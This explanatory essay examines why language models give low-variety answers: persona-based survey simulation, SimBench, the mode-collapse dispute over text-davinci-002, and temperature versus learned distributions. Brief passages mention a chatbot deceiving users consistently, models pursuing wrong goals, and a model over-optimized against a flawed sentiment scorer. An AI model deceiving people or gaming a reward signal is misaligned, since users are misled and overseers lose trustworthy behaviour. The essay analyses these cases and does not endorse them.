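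An accurate model with greedy decoding would show the same pattern, as the 40% and 60% groups did. Gemini ran at temperature 0, so its results can't separate the effect of decoding from that of the learned distribution. Repeated answers at temperature 0 are nearly identical, so the unpredictable part of Gemini's variance must come mostly from combinations of attributes that the regression missed. GPT-5-mini is more informative because it ran at its fixed default temperature of 1. When Suchecki and Florès ran 1,000 of the personas three times each, the variation between runs was only 12% of the unpredictable variance among people.

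Real people with the same 31 attributes differ in their personal histories and in other ways that the persona leaves out, even though any one person's repeated answers would vary little. The model isn't given this information, so only random variation in its answers could reflect those differences.

The two ways of losing variety appeared on different questions. Asked how interested they were in politics, 89% of GPT-5-mini's simulated people chose "quite interested", compared with 33% of real people. Only 0.1% of the two models' answers were "not at all interested", compared with 20% of real people's. This resembles the groups at 60% and 70%, which greedy decoding made unanimous. Asked whether obedience is the most important value for children to learn, the simulated people split sharply by persona. For both models, the variance predictable from the persona was 1.22 times the total variance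 in real people's answers, which is closer to the stereotypes in the other example.

The models relied most on attributes whose meaning was close to the question. For GPT-5-mini, the value a person placed on equal treatment accounted for 67% of the predictable variance in support for reducing income differences. Among real people it accounted for 14%, and country was the best predictor. Prompt order may have contributed, because the personal values always came just before the question. When Suchecki and Florès removed the three most influential attributes for each question, about half of the predictable variance disappeared, and the model relied more heavily on a few of the remaining attributes.

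### Do base models simulate divided opinion better?

If post-training causes the narrowness, base models should predict answers better than post-trained models where people disagree. *SIMBENCH* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 20 datasets of human answers, including opinion polls, moral dilemmas and economic choices. The models had to predict how a group's answers would be spread over the options. A perfect prediction scores 100, and one no better than an even spread scores 0.

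Hu and colleagues compared 13 base models with their instruction-tuned versions. On questions where people mostly agreed, tuning raised the score by up to 40 points. This benefit shrank steadily as human answers became more divided (its correlation with the entropy of those answers was −0.94). Above about 80% of the maximum entropy, the base models did better. This result only compares base models with tuned ones, so it doesn't imply that a base model's own score rises as people become more divided.

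Hu and colleagues read the base models' probabilities for the option letters and asked the tuned models to state percentages. They did not sample answers from either type of model, so no decoder was involved, but the two types differed in how they were measured as well as in training. Liu and colleagues' survey comparison showed that stated percentages can be much more spread out than the probabilities behind a model's actual answers. So when simulated respondents each pick one option, tuning could reduce their variety more than SimBench suggests.

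The scoring also favors base models on divided questions. Hu and colleagues divide the error on each question by the average error, across the dataset, of predicting an even spread of answers. Suppose this average is 0.3. A model that always predicted an even spread would score 67 on a divided question where its error was 0.1, and −67 on a consensus question where its error was 0.5. It would score well on divided questions without using any information about people's opinions. The best base model scored only 15.9 overall, so some of the base models' advantage may come from making predictions close to an even spread.

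Hu and colleagues also estimated how much of tuning's effect came from lower entropy. Lower entropy reduced the models' scores by 1.74 points on average, while the direct effect, probably from following instructions better, raised them by 6.46. The two effects may be separable. Centaur, a Llama model trained on people's choices in psychology experiments, scored higher than its base model and kept the ability to represent divided answers. But it scored only 8.5 overall, compared with 16.6 for the ordinary chat version.

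### Rival explanations

Li and colleagues suggest that models concentrate on common answers because training rewards accuracy. They call this the accuracy-optimization hypothesis. If 60% of a group say "yes", a model that answers "yes" 60% of the time matches a random member in 52% of cases (0.6² + 0.4²), while one that always answers "yes" matches in 60%. Li and colleagues prove that always giving the most common answer maximizes the number of matches for any set of options. Individual accuracy can therefore improve while the distribution gets worse, as Wang and colleagues observed.

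But the proof doesn't apply to pretraining, because cross-entropy is lowest when the model matches the 60/40 split. The argument fits some kinds of post-training better. If training rewards each answer separately and nothing keeps the model close to its starting point, the model gets the highest average reward by always giving the best-rewarded answer. However, developers don't usually train chat models to guess survey answers, so this tendency would have to carry over from other tasks.

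The models were also less accurate than the hypothesis would suggest, so their narrow range of answers was not centered on the right ones. On the abortion question, they matched people in 44% to 49% of cases, whereas always choosing the group's most common answer would have matched in 56%. In Suchecki and Florès's experiment, the models' answers correlated at 0.26 to 0.28 with those of the people behind the personas, compared with 0.44 for predictions from a regression on the human data.

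Biased training text could explain why simulated answers center on the wrong value. Li and colleagues discuss this as the biased-sample hypothesis, in which some people's opinions appear in the training data more often than others'. People who write about politics online are probably more interested in it than the average person, which would fit the simulated answers about political interest. But cross-entropy training should preserve whatever variety the biased sample contains. Biased pretraining data also can't by itself explain why a base model and its tuned version differ, since both learned from the same pretraining text.

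Post-training may also discourage particular opinions. On questions about manipulativeness and belief in conspiracies, even the best models in SimBench often matched human answers less closely than an even spread across the options would. In Lam and colleagues' study, GPT-5.4 showed almost no variety on eight questions, seven of which asked whether acts such as theft, bribery or terrorism were justifiable. A chat model trained never to condone terrorism may refuse to condone it under any persona. Such training can't fully explain the low variety, because GPT-5-mini also gave nearly identical answers on a harmless topic, interest in politics.

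Over-determination is more a description of the pattern than a rival cause. Suchecki and Florès compare the model to a judge who estimates from a few clues what someone with a given profile would say. They don't claim to show which stage of training produces this behavior. The prompt's wording may encourage it, since a request to answer "from the perspective of this consumer profile" can reasonably mean giving that profile's typical answer.

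Asking for a random member of the group instead might not help much, because chat models are bad at drawing from distributions they can describe. Having the model state percentages and then drawing answers from them at random would restore variety within groups. But the simulated answers would be only as accurate as the percentages, and the best model in SimBench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8 out of 100.

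## What can low variety show about a model's character?

Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave Jang and colleagues the number 47 in all 200 replies, but this may not mean that the model prefers 47. People make the same inference about a model's opinions and beliefs. If a chatbot answers a moral question identically ten times, they take the answer as the model's own view.

Low variety is weak evidence about a model's character. It may come from the decoder or from training text that has little variety itself. A model can also be unsure and still give the same answer every time. Paul Christiano, who helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) at OpenAI, gave the example of a yes-or-no question to which a model assigns an 80% chance of "yes". A model that imitates people might answer "Yes" in 80% of its replies and "No" in the rest, which gives an entropy of 0.72 bits. A model trained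 to be helpful should answer "Probably" every time, which gives an entropy of zero even though the model is just as uncertain.

### Predictors and dispositions

On one view, a base model only predicts text. Its probabilities estimate what a writer would put next and express no preference of the model's own. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, develop this view for chatbots. The text so far usually fits many possible characters, and each sample continues it as one of them might. They call the model and its sampling procedure a simulator and the characters simulacra, terms they take from the pseudonymous researcher Janus. In their view, the simulator has no beliefs or goals, though a character can appear to have them.

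If this is right, ancestral samples should vary about as much as the texts that fit the prompt, and any skew should follow the character. The model should produce people's favorite numbers more often when the prompt is about someone picking a number, and give each face equal probability when the prompt is about a fair die.

The other view is that models have stable dispositions, which are tendencies to favor certain outputs more than the training text would predict and which persist when the character or setting changes. A disposition need not involve feelings. On this view, ancestral samples should lean the same way even where different writers would disagree.

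Both views may be right about different models. Shanahan and colleagues discuss base models and write that it is unclear how well their account holds after fine-tuning. A skew in a base model may also be an approximation error, rather than an accurate reflection of its training text or a disposition, because a pure predictor can predict badly.

### The dispute over mode collapse

In *Mysteries of mode collapse*, Janus (2022) argued that post-training had turned a GPT-3 model into something other than a predictor. Janus compared davinci, a base model, with text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. When asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with slightly more on 42. The tuned model put much more probability on 97 than on any other number. Across other prompts, its most likely number was usually 97, 33 or 42, with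 a probability of roughly 10% to 70%. Janus read these probabilities directly from the models, so the decoder could not have caused the difference.

Janus also asked text-davinci-002 for stories in the style of the web forum 4chan, told by a lawyer hired to represent Google's chatbot LaMDA. The lawyer kept leaving almost as soon as each story began. The tuning data can't have contained many such stories, so Janus inferred that the narrowing had spread to kinds of text the tuning never covered.

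In a third test, Janus changed words in the middle of the model's answer to a version of the question "Are bugs real?" and let it continue at temperature 0. The answer often still ended with nearly the same sentence, that everyone must decide for themselves. Janus called such endings attractors and had found none in the base model. Using temperature 0 makes this test less convincing because it hides every alternative ending. But the tuned model also gave most tokens in the answer a very high probability, and those probabilities don't depend on the decoder.

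A reader who checked the plain question "Are bugs real?" found more variety than the post suggested. The model began with "Yes" 38% of the time and with "There" 36% of the time, and the answers beginning with "There" usually went on to say that there is no simple answer. At temperature 0 it would therefore always confirm that bugs are real, whereas Janus's version of the question always led to the evasive answer. Someone who used only greedy decoding could conclude that the model held a firm view, but which view would depend on the wording.

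The post's title originally attributed the model's low variety to RLHF, which rewards a model for answers that people prefer. Janus corrected this later that month. OpenAI had fine-tuned text-davinci-002 on examples written by people and on model outputs that human raters had given the top score, rather than training it with RLHF. The correction did not affect the post's measurements.

In March 2023, researchers at Conjecture, the company where Janus had done the original work, tested text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF. According to *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* (2023), the model did not settle on 97. Across four random-number prompts, the base, fine-tuned and RLHF models did not rank consistently by entropy. The researchers concluded that they had no strong reason to expect RLHF to cause more collapse than other fine-tuning. They noted that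 RLHF, unlike most ordinary fine-tuning, usually includes a KL penalty that keeps a model close to its starting point.

The researchers measured the entropy of a single token after four prompts. Their result shows that RLHF need not produce that particular collapse, but we can infer little from it about stories or opinions. They added that OpenAI's report on GPT-4, released after they had written the post, showed lower entropy on some tasks after RLHF.

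They also tried to reproduce the story result with davinci, the older base model, sampling ten stories at a temperature of 0.3. The lawyer left in six, and three of the other four became repetitive, which is common at low temperatures. A temperature of 0.3 also turns a twofold difference in probability between two continuations into a tenfold one. The test therefore shows that leaving was already a fairly probable continuation for a base model, but it can't show that davinci's learned distribution was as narrow as that of text-davinci-002.

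One commenter objected that the Conjecture researchers' measure would miss the problem, because a model can have many choices at each word and still always reach the same outcome. The commenter cited a story that Janus had heard from Christiano, about an OpenAI model trained too hard to produce positive text. Its continuations ended up describing a wedding party whatever the opening, though the entropy of each token might have been quite normal. The researchers replied that they had tried to compare whole completions using embeddings, but gave up because similar completions had embeddings that were far apart. Karouzos and colleagues later found the pattern the commenter described in OLMo 3, whose stories lost variety in meaning but not in wording.

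The dispute did not settle which training method was responsible for text-davinci-002's behavior. Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, said that the highly rated outputs used to train it came from a mix of earlier models, with few or none from base models. If some of those earlier models had been through RLHF, fine-tuning could have copied their low variety. Separating the methods requires measuring variety after each stage of training, as *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (2024) did, but neither side could do this with OpenAI's models.

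### Blaming the decoder for what is in the weights

People can mistake a decoding effect for a trait of the model, or a trait of the model for a decoding effect. Some people made the second mistake when they responded to Janus's findings by asking whether tuning had merely lowered the temperature.

If fine-tuning only multiplied every logit by a number c, a user could recover the base model's distribution exactly by setting the temperature to c. Christiano thought this was partly true. In his view, much of what fine-tuning teaches a model is to give its temperature-0 answer wherever possible, and scaling up all the logits would generalize to new prompts in much the same way. He added that the real effect is somewhat more complicated, since fine-tuned models avoid some of the faults of greedy decoding.

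Scaling the logits cannot change which token is most probable, so comparing the models' most probable tokens tests the idea. Suppose a base model gives 42 a probability of 2% and each of the other hundred integers 0.98%. A temperature of about 0.13 would raise 42 to 70% and lower 97 to 0.3%, but no temperature would make 97 the most probable. These integers are single tokens for the GPT-3 models, so they avoid the complication with cities that share a first token.

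Janus found that the tuned model's ranking of the numbers seemed unrelated to davinci's ranking or to that of code-davinci-002, from which OpenAI had more probably built text-davinci-002. So tuning had changed which numbers the model favored as well as how strongly it favored them. Sharpening better describes other cases, such as the number 7 in West and Potts's experiment.

Janus also raised the temperature on the question about bugs. At 1.4, little changed. At 1.9, the text soon turned into nonsense, but it followed the usual template until then. Christiano, who was skeptical of Janus's broader conclusions, agreed that a higher temperature alone can't restore the lost entropy.

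Someone who blames the decoder for this kind of narrowness may misjudge the model and choose the wrong fix. A survey researcher might assume that a model has learned the full range of public opinion and that a restrictive decoding setting is hiding it. There is little reason to assume this about GPT-5-mini, which Suchecki and Florès ran at a temperature of 1. A developer might sample many solutions to a problem at a high temperature and expect real alternatives, when most would be the same solution in different words.

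Changing the temperature changes a model's probabilities even when the effect is too small to notice, so people can also wrongly conclude that the setting does nothing. *mode collapse*, a page on the writer Gwern Branwen's website, describes the setting as useless for tuned models because the distribution is the same at every temperature. This is often an accurate description of what users see. In Jang and colleagues' test, for example, GPT-4o was so much more likely to choose A than B that a user who drew 200 replies at a temperature of 2 would probably still have seen only A.

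Even if changing a decoding setting has little effect on a model's output, the weights may still contain alternatives. When Janus's prompt imitated a Python session, text-davinci-002 spread its random numbers more evenly than davinci did. The same code inside a chat worked much less well. The low variety came from the weights, but it depended on the kind of text the model was continuing.

### Asking for the answer again

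Shanahan and colleagues propose a test of whether a chatbot has committed to something. A user asks it to think of an object without naming it, as in the game of 20 questions, and then asks yes-or-no questions. The user then gives up, asks what the object was, and has the chatbot regenerate that last reply several times. Shanahan and colleagues expect that the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that also fits all its earlier answers. This could not happen if it had chosen one object at the start.

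If regenerated replies name different objects, there is a strong argument that nothing in the conversation had fixed the object, because each regeneration starts from the same text and the model computes its probabilities from that text.

Identical replies are much harder to interpret. Suppose four objects still fit the answers, and the model gives them probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%.

| Decoder | Probability of the top object | Chance that ten regenerations all agree |
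|---|---|---|
| Ancestral sampling | 40% | 0.01% |
| T = 0.2 | 79% | 9% |
| Greedy | 100% | 100% |

Greedy decoding would make any model look committed to one object. Even with ancestral sampling, the replies might agree only because the earlier answers rule out everything except, say, an elephant. One way to check is to present the same questions and answers as a game between two other people and ask the model what the object was. If it names the same objects as often as it did in its own game, its replies reflect the clues and not an earlier choice.

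A chatbot also can't pick an object at random and silently remember it, because a random choice is lost unless it is written in the text. Without a written record, the chatbot could only be committed to an object that it would pick every time a game began with the same words. Shanahan and colleagues note that an easy solution is to let it write the object down in a hidden monologue. If the software keeps that monologue in the context, regenerating the last reply will normally return the same object at any ordinary temperature. To see how much the choice varies, the user would have to regenerate the monologue too.

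A model may also settle on an answer partway through a reply. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) reports that, on questions with a fixed set of answers, the model's choice became stable and could be read from its internal activations before the answer appeared in the text, even when the answer was wrong. Regenerating the whole reply might give a different answer, but regenerating only the last few words would nearly always give the same one. So variation between whole replies shows that the prompt had not determined the answer, though the model may still have settled on it before writing it down.

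Shanahan and colleagues also use regeneration to classify false statements. They expect replies to vary widely in content if a chatbot is making something up, and to be nearly the same each time if its weights contain wrong information. A chatbot playing a deceiver might also be consistent, so they suggest comparing its conversations with different users. A dishonest car dealer would lie about a car's age to a buyer who knows only its mileage, and about the mileage to one who knows only its age.

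With greedy decoding, a chatbot would give the same answer every time, so anything it made up would look like wrong information stored in its weights. Post-training can have a similar effect on its own. Claude's answer of 47 wasn't a mistake about any fact, yet its replies were as consistent as if it were. The test therefore works best on base models, which Shanahan and colleagues designed it for.

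Low variety can also mislead research on how AI systems fail. Anthropic contrasts systems that consistently pursue the wrong goal with systems whose failures are unpredictable and follow no goal. Under greedy decoding, an erratic model could look consistent because it would repeat the same mistake whenever it got the same prompt.

A few regenerations are rarely enough to estimate how often an answer occurs. *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models* (2025), which tests whether models can keep an unstated object in mind, reports that estimates fluctuated with fewer than 50 runs and became stable at around 150.

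### Disposition or approximation error?

A skew comes from the decoder if it disappears under ancestral sampling, and from the learned distribution if it remains. A skew in the learned distribution may still be an accurate prediction. If people in the training text often say 42, a good predictor should favor 42 too. Only a skew stronger than the one in the training text needs another explanation, and further checks can help to tell whether it reflects a disposition or an approximation error.

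| Check | Suggests a disposition | Suggests an approximation error |
|---|---|---|
| Change the wording, character or setting | The skew keeps its direction | The skew changes direction or disappears |
| Train again on the same data from a different random start | The skew returns | Each model has a different skew |
| Use a larger or better-trained model | The skew stays or grows as the loss falls | The skew shrinks as the loss falls |
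| Try related tasks | The skew predicts other choices | The skew is confined to one kind of prompt |

None of these checks is decisive alone. An error that all networks of the same type share would appear in every training run. Some errors shrink very slowly with model size, as Cao and colleagues found for excess entropy in prose, so a skew that persists after a tenfold increase in size could still be an error. Cross-entropy barely constrains answers to rare prompts, so a strong skew on an unusual request may be an accident of how the model generalized.

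The preference for 97 does poorly on these checks. Small changes to the prompt usually left the favorite number the same, but entirely different prompts often changed it. The Python prompt nearly removed the skew, and text-davinci-003 didn't show it. Across question prompts, text-davinci-002 still strongly favored some number, and that tendency is better evidence of a disposition than the preference for 97.

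Models have stable skews of their own. *Forty Questions* (2026) shows that one-word answers to requests such as naming a mammal or a dessert can identify which of 94 models wrote them. Accuracy was between 11% and 15% with one question, about 80% with ten, and between 96% and 98% with 25, compared with about 1% for guessing. It was measured on answers that had not been used to choose the questions, so the skews must recur from one sample to the next.

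Being able to tell models apart by their output suggests that they don't all reproduce the habits of the same web text, but the differences need not reflect character. An approximation error fixed in the weights would identify a model just as well, and a difference in default decoder settings might too. Before treating a model's favorite dessert as part of its character, one would want evidence that it predicts something else the model does.

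Calling a post-trained model's skew an error requires a standard other than the training text, because its developers were no longer trying to match that text. The model that always wrote about weddings had a very general skew. It appeared across openings from a collection of fiction, and at least once the model ended the story it was given and started an unrelated one about a wedding. Christiano suggests that the program scoring the model's text for positive sentiment probably rated weddings as positive with more confidence than other happy events. If so, the skew was a real disposition of the model that came from a flaw in the scoring program.
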